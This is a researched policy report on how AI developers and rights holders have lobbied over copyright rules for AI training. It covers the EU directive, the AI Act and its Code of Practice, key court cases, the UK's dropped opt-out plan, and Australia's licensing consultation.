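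## How have developers tried to shape European Union copyright rules?

EU law has no fair use defence. Its main rule on AI training is a statutory exception that legislators adopted in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Developers have mostly defended that exception in Brussels and tried to limit the duties that the EU's AI Act added in 2024. Many rights holders want the exception narrowed or want payment in return for it.

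### Who may mine, and who may object

The exception is part of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 is the exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Rights holders cannot opt out of it or enforce contracts that forbid the mining it allows.

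Article 4 is the general exception, which rights holders can opt out of. It covers mining of lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including profit, and lets people keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The directive doesn't specify exactly what counts as lawful access or how to make a valid opt-out, which Jensen (2026) criticises in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*. Jensen wrote the report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He also objects that the directive makes rights holders do the work of opting out and gives them no payment if they don't opt out.

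A newspaper can opt out by adding a few lines to its robots.txt file, but a freelance photographer whose picture appears on the newspaper's site can't edit that file. Nor can a songwriter edit the file of a site where a fan has posted their lyrics. They would need an opt-out attached to the work, such as a tag inside the image file, and developers and rights holders are arguing about whether crawlers should have to look for one.

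When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2016, it included only the research exception. Research libraries and technology groups campaigned for one that also covered companies, and the European Parliament and the member states added Article 4 during the negotiations. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, says legislators could not have fully anticipated generative AI. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019, two months before the EU adopted the directive. The society thinks Article 4 can cover some training operations but "certainly not all aspects or stages" of building and running a model.

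The history doesn't settle how far Article 4 reaches, because legislators chose a broad definition, and a broad rule can apply to technology that its drafters never imagined. But hardly anyone debated the question in 2019, which weakens any claim that Europe's creators lost the argument then.

### What the AI Act added

Legislators knew about generative AI by the time they passed the AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. Developers have a good argument that this duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training at all, but that doesn't mean Article 4 permits every copy a developer makes.

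Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. In 2023 the Parliament wanted a summary of the copyrighted material. The final duty covers all training content, but the Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. That wording helps developers, who had said detailed disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors.

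The Commission issued a template for the summaries in July 2025. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies can list fewer. The list might therefore omit a small regional newspaper that a developer scraped. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, called the template "alarmingly superficial", according to Jensen. It asked for a list of every scraped domain, separate entries for licensed and unlicensed datasets, and a right for publishers to demand answers by a deadline.

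Recital 106 extends the copyright-policy duty to models trained abroad. Its stated purpose is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. The Next Web presents the recital as a direct answer to the American government's position on training.

The legal force of Recital 106 is less certain. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but does not create a duty by itself. Recital 106 also gives rights holders very little power over training outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so a French novelist probably can't use French copyright law to sue over copies that a company made in Virginia, and the AI Act gives her no claim for damages. The recital does give the Commission some power over foreign training, because the Act leaves enforcement to the Commission, which may fine a provider up to 3% of its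 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's copyright duties are short, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025. The table compares four duties in the last public draft with their final versions.

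| Duty | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pirate sites | "Reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away from them | Keep crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to identify and follow them | Follow those that standards bodies have adopted, or that are widely used and generally agreed |
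| Datasets collected by others | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the collector's crawler obeyed robots.txt | No such duty |
| Infringing output | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises works and repeatedly reproduces them | "Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing reproduction |

Rights holders had attacked the phrase "reasonable efforts", which they saw as a lower standard than existing law, because copyright infringement doesn't normally depend on how hard the infringer tried to avoid it. The final text dropped the phrase from its provisions on pirate sites and output. CCIA had complained in March 2025 that the copyright and transparency duties were still too far-reaching and threatened trade secrets. Developers gained most on datasets collected by others. The first draft had asked them to check a dataset's copyright position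 before signing a contract for it, the third draft weakened that duty, and the final text left it out.

That omission matters because much training data comes through intermediaries such as Common Crawl. A signatory promises to obey robots.txt when it crawls the web or has someone crawl on its behalf, but it makes no promise about datasets that others have already collected. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs still applies to such data, but developers have less guidance on what they must check. The experts did not say which submission led to which change, so the results are consistent with the two sides' requests but don't prove that lobbying produced them.

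Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google signed but warned that departures from existing EU copyright law could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

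Kaplan has a point about output, because the Act does not explicitly require safeguards against infringing answers. But copyright law already forbids many of those answers, so a developer that signs the Code mainly agrees to prevent what it could be sued for anyway. Although Meta refused to sign, it still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

On 30 July 2025, a broad coalition of rights holders also criticised the Code and the template, calling them a "missed opportunity to provide meaningful protection of intellectual property rights", according to Jensen. Most large developers were willing to sign the Code, which suggests that they could accept its duties, so opposition from both sides doesn't mean it is a fair compromise.

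### The argument over which opt-outs count

The Code left open which opt-outs, apart from robots.txt, are "generally agreed", and that question has become a separate subject of lobbying. The Commission asked for views on possible opt-out methods in early 2026 and planned to reach agreement in two workshops. Participants at the June workshop disagreed so widely that the Commission postponed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* (Boniface de Champris, 2026), a post on CCIA's blog.

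De Champris says none of the seven methods under discussion is fit for purpose. He objects most to TDMRep, which French publishers developed, and CAWG, which puts information about a work's creator in the file's metadata. Metadata can be altered, websites routinely strip it out, and it can't reliably show who owns a work. He wants the Commission to leave the matter to international standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical protocols.

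His technical objections are serious. Anyone could add a tag to a picture they don't own, and a photographer's genuine tag may disappear when a website compresses the file. But relying on robots.txt leaves that photographer with no way to opt out on other people's sites. Standards bodies also work by consensus, so developers can keep using work, tagged or not, while the discussions continue, except where an existing protocol covers it.

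De Champris also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, which left AI developers underrepresented. If so, the complaint is fair, because the process was supposed to be inclusive. The exclusion would also be a change from the drafting of the Code, when developers had their own workshops.

### Photographs, lyrics and dolphins

European courts have begun to test the limits of the two exceptions. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed a claim by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a German non-profit whose image datasets developers have used for training. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* calls the ruling the first major EU decision on mining and AI. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photos from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its caption. The court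 treated this as scientific research under Germany's version of Article 3 because LAION gave its dataset away. It therefore did not have to decide whether Article 4 applied.

A higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 and also relied on Article 4. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, had forbidden automated use, but the judges were not persuaded that software could have read and acted on such a ban in 2021. Both rulings concerned the making of a dataset and did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on it.

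OpenAI lost a copyright case in Munich in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court accepted that the Article 4 exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training set. It held that the exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because storing them goes beyond analysing them. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

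The reasoning would not make all training unlawful, since a model that learned how German songs rhyme without retaining any of them would not raise this problem. But developers can't easily show that a large model has retained nothing, and the ruling gives rights holders a way around Article 4 whenever a chatbot can reproduce their work.

*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026), a study that discloses funding from Google, describes a case that has taken the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Like Company, which owns a Hungarian news site, sued Google for using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. A Budapest court then asked the Court of Justice whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The Budapest court also asked two questions about chatbot answers.

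Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is a member of the Court of Justice of the European Union who proposes how the judges should decide, and they often agree but don't have to. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company was also relying on a special right that press publishers have over online uses of their publications, and Szpunar did not think training was such a use.

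In Szpunar's (2026) view, set out in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Article 4 generally permits training. He also rejects the argument that the treaty limits on copyright exceptions require a narrower reading. This is the most favourable statement developers have had from a European court so far, but it is only advice, and he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

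Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports two conditions for relying on Article 4. Developers must not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar considers robots.txt suitable, but thinks a ban in a website's terms of use could also count if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Language models can read such a ban far better than the crawlers of 2021 could, so the second condition may become harder for developers to satisfy as their models improve. The first condition would rule out Article 4 as a defence for anyone who trained on Library Genesis, as OpenAI did with its earlier models.

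Szpunar was tougher on chatbot answers, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with that part. He thinks Google may infringe the publisher's right when Gemini looks up an article to answer a question, if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. Gemini may report the same facts in different words, so it could tell a user about the singer and the dolphins. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

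That may be too little for many publishers, because a reader who learns all the facts from a chatbot may not visit the site, even if the chatbot repeats none of the article's phrases. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) disputes the economics behind the opinion. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with the developers. If they can't, a right to refuse is worth little to a small Hungarian news site, which needs the readers Google sends more than Google needs its articles.

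The judges had begun deliberating but had set no date for a judgment when Szpunar gave his opinion. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that Hungarian courts have sent the Court two more cases on generative AI. If the judges follow his advice and decline to answer the training questions in this case, they may be able to answer them in one of those.

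### Reopening the directive

The European Parliament has sided with rights holders. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported that on 10 March 2026 the Parliament urged new rules to protect creative work from AI training. The vote followed a report by Axel Voss, a German conservative member, whose 2025 draft had proposed that courts presume a developer used a work if the developer failed to meet its transparency duties. The Parliament's resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose a new EU copyright law.

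The Commission opened a consultation on 29 September 2026, after an earlier call for evidence. It covers the use of copyrighted content in AI, piracy of live events, payments to musicians and scientific research, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis et la voie*. One part of the questionnaire is about licensing and enforcement for generative AI. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026), a French trade report, says the Commission has "targeted changes" to the law in mind, which suggests something less than a new directive. The consultation closed on the day Szpunar delivered his opinion, so most respondents wrote without knowing his view.

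Developers' allies want to keep Article 4 and make its opt-out more predictable. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise and asks for standard, machine-readable ways to reserve rights. He opposes requiring a licence for every item and presuming that developers have used copyrighted work. Meta paid for the research. Biga openly acknowledges a trade-off, since easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He suggests that copyright could instead protect creators when a model produces output. That would help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot reproduces, but it would pay nothing to one whose songs were used only to train a model.

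Many rights holders want payment and proof of use. Jensen's report, published three weeks after the Parliament's vote, takes up many of their concerns. His draft resolution asks governments to declare that the mining exceptions do not apply to AI training. It also calls for full disclosure of training data, fair payment and, when negotiations fail, binding arbitration in which each side names a final price. Like Voss, Jensen wants a presumption of use against developers that are not transparent.

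The dolphin case shows why that presumption matters to both sides. Szpunar considered Like Company's questions on training hypothetical, partly because nobody could show that its articles were in Gemini's training data. Only Google knows what is in that data. With a presumption, Google would have to open its records or accept that it had used the articles, though it could still argue that Article 4 allowed this. Developers would face many more claims, some from people whose work they had never used.

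In its response to the consultation, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, instead proposed an EU register of opt-outs and a broader research exception that would allow partnerships with companies (*Key Issues*, 2026). It also proposed a levy to support open information, without giving individual rights holders a right to payment. A register would help a photographer who can't edit a newspaper's robots.txt file, if developers could match her pictures to her entry.

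If the Court adopts Szpunar's reading of Article 4, rights holders who want to exclude training from it will have to persuade the Commission to propose a change and then win over both the member states and the Parliament. Developers content with Article 4 need only one of those steps to fail.

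## Why did the United Kingdom drop its plan for a training exception?

In December 2024 the UK government said it wanted to let developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the rights holder opted out. It dropped that preference in March 2026. By then rights holders had campaigned hard against the plan, several leading developers had asked for a broader exception, and officials could not show that the plan would bring much AI training to Britain. Ministers had no replacement ready, so the law did not change.

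### The exceptions of 2014 and 2022

The UK has had an exception for data mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. Researchers who already have lawful access to a work may copy it to analyse it by computer, and must acknowledge the source where practicable. A university team can run software over the journals its library subscribes to, but a company can't do the same to build a product. It is less clear what happens if the university later sells its model. RELX, which publishes journals, wanted official guidance saying that the university would then need licences from the copyright owners.

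The previous, Conservative government planned a much broader exception. After a 2021 consultation, it decided to allow text and data mining for any commercial purpose, with no opt-out for rights holders, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It announced the plan in 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, and withdrew it in 2023. Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* attributes the withdrawal to "intense lobbying from the creative industries".

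### The consultation

Labour took office in July 2024 and reopened the question that December. The government consulted the public on whether to leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad mining exception, or create an exception with an opt-out. It preferred the exception with an opt-out, along with a requirement that developers be open about their training data. This would have brought UK law close to Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive.

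The government rejected the more extreme options, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. It thought that requiring licences in every case would make the UK "a less attractive location for AI development", and that a broad exception was "highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative and media sectors".

The opt-out was meant as a compromise, but several of the developers it was supposed to help didn't want it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked for the broad exception. OpenAI told the UK government that fair use had given it the legal certainty to invest in the United States, although it was still arguing that defence in court. It also feared that an opt-out would require a new legal review for each training run, to find which works had been opted out since the last one. OpenAI wanted only "high level" disclosure requirements, and warned that publishing more could affect competition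 between developers and even national security, according to Press Gazette.

OpenAI and Google published their submissions in April 2025 because a House of Commons committee asked them to, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation unpacking the submissions from Google and OpenAI*. OpenAI's covering post, *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), presented the company's proposals as a way to make the UK "the AI capital of Europe".

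Google supported an opt-out, along with a separate exception for commercial research. But according to the law firm Wiggin, it rejected the idea that reserving rights was a step towards licensing, and thought that training on the open web must be free. A publisher that opted out could therefore keep its pages out of Google's models but shouldn't expect an offer of payment. Many rights holders would have been unhappy with those terms even if the opt-out had worked perfectly.

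Smaller technology companies were split. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British firms, backed the broad exception because it thought anything else would favour big technology companies. Some members of techUK, the main trade body, accepted the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with the EU. The IP Federation, which represents companies that own a lot of intellectual property, wanted the government to enact the opt-out without delay.

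The published lists of ministers' meetings are too brief to show how much access each side had. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress under Section 137* (2025) describes the formal meetings in more detail. The technology and culture secretaries held three roundtables in July and September 2025 with people from the creative industries, the media, AI companies and universities. Four expert working groups, with more than 50 members in total, met in November and December.

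Both sides attended these meetings, which all took place after the consultation closed. The meetings don't show whom ministers listened to in 2024, when ministers chose the opt-out, and that would be a better test of developers' influence.

### 11,520 responses

The government received 10,110 responses through its online survey and another 1,410 by email. A team of about 80 officials read them all without using AI. The government published the survey respondents' preferences in December 2025 and added those of the email respondents in March 2026.

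| Option | Survey only | Survey and email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |

More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated, but these don't explain the level of support for requiring licences in every case. Even if all of those people had answered the survey and chosen that option, over 80% of the remaining survey respondents would still have chosen it.

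The percentages are good evidence that creators cared a great deal and were well organised. But they don't reliably measure public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a consultation, and Britain has far more musicians, writers and illustrators than AI companies.

Groups representing rights holders opposed the opt-out for both practical and principled reasons. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out large numbers of works one by one would be "impossible" for an individual. The Motion Picture Association, whose members have many lawyers, also objected to making owners do the work of protecting their rights. UK Music objected on principle, saying that consent "must be obtained, never assumed", so better opt-out technology could not have met its objection.

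Musicians also released an album of near-silence, recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. Its 12 track titles spell out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". According to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), the organiser was Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI because it treated training as fair use. Elton John and Paul McCartney also criticised the government. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, told the authors' collecting society ALCS that the concern went well beyond such stars (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026).

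### The fight over the data bill

While officials were reading the responses, the House of Lords tried to legislate on copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, raised the issue through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with how organisations share data.

The main purpose of her amendments was to make developers disclose which works they had used, so that rights holders could enforce existing law. An early version would also have made developers with links to the UK follow UK copyright law wherever they trained their models. The amendments did not forbid the exception that ministers preferred.

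Both Houses must normally agree on a bill's text before it becomes law. In the spring of 2025 the Lords put a disclosure duty into the bill several times, and the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, took it out each time. At one point MPs relied on financial privilege, the Commons' claim to control public spending, which let them reject the duty without debating its merits. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* calls these exchanges "protracted", and they delayed a bill that the government wanted for other reasons.

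The Lords eventually gave way in June 2025. In return, the Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report before 18 March 2026, as Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation* sets out. The assessment had to cover all four options and their effects on individuals and on small and large businesses. The report had to make proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and consider AI models developed abroad.

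Kidron did not get a disclosure duty, but the government now had to set out the economic case for its preferred option by a fixed date, and that case turned out to be weak.

### The report of March 2026

The government said in its report that the opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It also declined to pursue the broad exception "at this time". It promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that any change would help both the economy and UK citizens.

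The government's reasoning on the opt-out applies to any country considering one. Nobody knew how many rights holders would use it. If most did, developers would still need licences for most of the valuable material, and little would change. If few did, perhaps because opting out was too difficult, the result would be close to the broad exception, which creators disliked even more. Neither outcome would have given both sides what the government had promised them.

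It was also unclear whether an exception would bring developers to Britain. They can choose where to train, and the government thought a new exception might not change that choice for many firms, given the other costs. The Startup Coalition argued that developers would train on British work whether or not its owners opted out, so Britain was only losing the economic benefit. But if developers can already do that elsewhere, they have little reason to move.

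Rights holders did not get what they asked for either. Most wanted stronger rules, and over 90% of those who answered the question on disclosure thought developers should reveal their sources. The government offered to develop "best practice" on disclosure and left open whether to legislate. It also refused to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, because developers might then withdraw those models from the UK, where many start-ups build on them.

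Several questions remained open:

- A narrower exception could cover scientific research or public purposes such as finding harmful material online. It might exclude models that generate work competing with the originals.
- Developers could train on any work they can lawfully access but have to pay for it, through a levy or a compulsory licence. The government doubted that the two sides would agree on a price.
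- A new right could protect people against digital copies of their face or voice.

The first of these could still give developers part of what they wanted. Google had asked for a commercial research exception in 2025, and the government noted that a focused exception was the most popular of the suggested alternatives.

### Why ministers retreated

Lawyers who followed the consultation mostly credit the campaign against the exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the campaign "well-coordinated" and treats the December 2025 statement as a sign of its success. The history supports this view, since governments of different parties proposed an exception in 2022 and 2024, and both gave up after the creative industries objected. The first withdrawal happened without a long fight over a bill or an impact assessment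 ordered by Parliament, so neither can have been essential.

A lack of votes in Parliament explains less of the decision than the fight in the Lords suggests. Labour had a majority in the Commons, the Lords backed down over disclosure, and Parliament never voted on the exception itself. But ministers had seen how much time peers could take up with an amendment to a bill on another subject, and a bill to create the exception would probably have gone worse for them.

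The government stresses the lack of evidence, which is a real reason but can't be the whole explanation. The evidence was no better in December 2024, when ministers announced that they preferred an exception with an opt-out. According to the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, they had also concluded then that existing law failed to meet their aims of control, access and transparency, yet they ended up keeping it. The campaign probably made the opt-out too difficult to pursue, and the lack of evidence then made it easier to drop the plan without adopting the stricter rules that rights holders wanted.

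Developers also contributed to the decision to drop the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a broader exception and Google attached conditions, so ministers were defending a compromise that had angry opponents and few committed supporters.

### Since the report

Google tried again in June 2026, when its head of UK public policy, Katie O'Donovan, argued that companies building AI in Britain have to go abroad to train a model, and that this "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the British industry. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026), a report from a music trade publication hostile to Google's position, points out that this argument depends on other countries continuing to allow training without permission. It concedes that a worldwide requirement to get permission is "a very big 'if'". The government had already accepted that the law keeps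 training out of Britain, but could not say whether changing the law would bring much of it in.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and made Kanishka Narayan a Cabinet-level minister for AI. The announcement did not mention intellectual property, according to the World IP Review headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government's overriding priority on AI was the safety and security of the British people, and did not mention copyright.

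Rights holders are also lobbying the new government. In August, Keeley (2026) appealed to the prime minister on musicians' behalf in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data and received more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied that it was looking at best practice, as it had promised in March.

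By October it was unclear which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright, and on the 13th Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask. She also asked when the government would launch its consultation on digital replicas, which it had planned for the summer, and when it would publish its review of how creators can control their work online (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). While the government delays, the law still favours rights holders, but they lack the disclosure they need to enforce it.

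### Getty's appeal

The courts could change the legal position before ministers do. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge later had the court's order record that Getty had fought the claims it dropped "all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned" them, so that nobody could say the court had ruled on them (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*).

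Getty's remaining claim was about imports. UK law forbids people to import an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights fit this description (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In November 2025 the judge accepted that a model can be an "article" even though it is intangible, but found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not contain Getty's pictures.

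Getty got permission to appeal that December. It argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy of any work. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model in Virginia on unlicensed British photographs could infringe copyright by bringing it into the UK. That would give rights holders much of what the government refused them in March and make it harder to avoid UK law by training abroad. Developers would then have a strong reason to ask Parliament to reverse the ruling. If Getty loses, O'Donovan's complaint still applies, because companies can keep training abroad and selling in Britain. Neither result would settle whether training inside the UK infringes copyright, because Getty abandoned that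 claim.

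## Why did Australia reopen the question after ruling an exception out?

Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but it did not rule out other changes to its copyright law. The government wanted AI companies to invest in the country, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made clear that copyright was an obstacle to training models there. By September 2026 ministers were consulting on two schemes that would let developers use many works without their owners' agreement. Neither scheme is law. The lobbying is unusually easy to follow because officials had to release briefing notes and emails, and a senator tabled the consultation paper in parliament.

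### What the government ruled out

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the question in an interim report in 2025. *Copyright and AI*, by the law firm MinterEllison, lists three options the Commission considered: leaving the law alone, making licensing easier, or amending the Copyright Act so that fair dealing covered text and data mining. Fair dealing is Australia's list of permitted purposes and is narrower than American fair use. The proposed exception would have let developers train without permission or licence fees, according to National Law Review. Stephen King, one of the commissioners, told a Senate committee in September that the Commission had chosen copyright as a case study to show why the government should check its laws for gaps.

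Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled the exception out on 26 October 2025, after creators had campaigned hard against it. ArtsHub's *Anatomy of a campaign*, written from the creators' side, credits the decision to years of coalition-building. The next day Rowland (2025) told parliament that the government had "no plans to weaken copyright protections", and acknowledged that some in the technology sector had wanted a change. In December the software trade group BSA (2025) still argued that the law might hold back AI development without an explicit exception.

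Rowland also said that the work was not over, SBS reported, and her department began consulting on licensing. A Treasury briefing note (2026) lists three options, which were to keep voluntary licensing or to adopt one of two forms of compulsory and collective licensing. The AIIA (2025), an Australian technology trade association, was already responding to these options that year. The 2026 meetings with Anthropic that later became public therefore can't be why the government began considering weaker forms of permission, because it was already doing so in 2025.

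### Anthropic's meetings with ministers

In February 2026 officials prepared for a meeting in Delhi with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), they wanted major investment, and they wanted to understand the company's problems with Australian copyright and what alternatives it had explored "outside the Copyright Act". In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, an official told Anthropic that the department "would welcome a meeting on copyright" and offered to invite colleagues from the Attorney-General's Department. Officials were evidently willing to discuss copyright with the company without being pushed.

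Amodei came to Canberra on 1 April. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' brief for his meeting with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), put encouraging Anthropic's investment first and also covered a memorandum of understanding on AI. The same day, the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) quoted the government's assurance that it was not considering a text and data mining exception.

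Amodei also met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to an AFP report on briefing notes that the government released on 13 July (*Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The Treasury told Chalmers that Anthropic's investment in model development and related infrastructure, such as data centres, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) puts the proposed investment at US$15 billion, so the widely reported $21.6 billion is in Australian dollars. Anthropic wanted certainty about what it might owe rights holders. It was particularly concerned about a "long tail" of small owners who are hard to identify and license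 from individually.

Amodei gave a milder account in public. On the day of his visit, ABC News' *Anthropic Boss Makes Big Call on Australian Copyright Dispute* (2026) reported that he said he was not trying to change Australia's mind about protecting artists' copyright. The Treasury's note partly supports him, as it records that Anthropic did not seek an outright exemption. But "clarity" is a misleading word for what the company needed. Australian law already requires permission, and clarifying it would not help a developer find thousands of unknown owners. The law would have to change so that either someone else could consent for those owners or the developer could go ahead without their consent.

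The Treasury was sceptical of Anthropic's legal argument. It noted that American courts had not settled whether training is fair use, and it advised Chalmers to refer Amodei to the Attorney-General's Department, which was running the copyright review. That department reported that Anthropic had made no submission to it on copyright, so the submissions to the review do not show the company's lobbying. Before the visit, Capital Brief had reported that Amodei was not expected to meet Rowland.

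### The creators' fund and the prime minister's promise

In early July, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that AI companies had offered to pay into a fund for creators every year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres in return for a text and data mining exemption (So, 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). This proposal goes further than the request in the Treasury's note. It is unclear how much of it was Anthropic's, because it came from AI companies in general and Anthropic declined to comment on the copyright negotiations.

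David Pocock, an independent senator, said the cabinet was considering a similar plan. He said developers would get a copyright exception in exchange for at least $50 billion of data centre investment and about $350 million a year for creators. Pocock called it "the ultimate dirty deal", and ministers rejected his description as inaccurate. If his figures are right and in Australian dollars, creators would get about US$243 million a year. That is roughly ten times what Amazon pays the *New York Times*, but it would have to cover a whole country's books, music, art and journalism.

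Josephine Johnston, who heads the Copyright Agency, objected that a fund would leave creators dependent on future governments' priorities and on "tech sector largesse". Her agency collects licence fees, so a fund could take away its business. But her objection is a good one, because a creator paid from a fund can't hold out for a better price.

Rights holders also lobbied. In May, 18 media and creative organisations, including News Corp and the public broadcaster ABC, signed a joint statement against relaxing the law. On 2 July, AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026) reported that a delegation led by APRA AMCOS, which licenses music, had gone to Parliament House to see the arts minister, Tony Burke. The delegation's open letter had more than 7,000 signatures. According to Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026), the offer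 of data centres had meanwhile divided the governing Labor party.

Albanese appeared to settle the matter on 15 July in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including "control of the price and value of their work", and that anything less was theft. The lawyer Bell read the government's plans as an express ban on unauthorised training. But Albanese also said he wanted more global firms to develop AI in Australia (University of Sydney, 2026). The law firm Hamilton Locke pointed out in *No free pass for AI* that the consultation was continuing, with statutory and collective licensing still among the options.

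### "AI on Australian Terms"

On 15 September, Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation paper called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the paper's two models.

Under the first, a developer that had made enough paid deals with rights holders could train on all other Australian material that the owners had not "digitally protected". If the threshold for "enough" were low, a developer might sign deals with one newspaper group and a few record labels and then use everyone else's work.

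Under the second, the developer would make a deal with a collecting society or similar body for each industry. This is a form of extended collective licensing, so a music licence would also cover musicians who had never joined the society. Creators could again keep their work out only by protecting it digitally.

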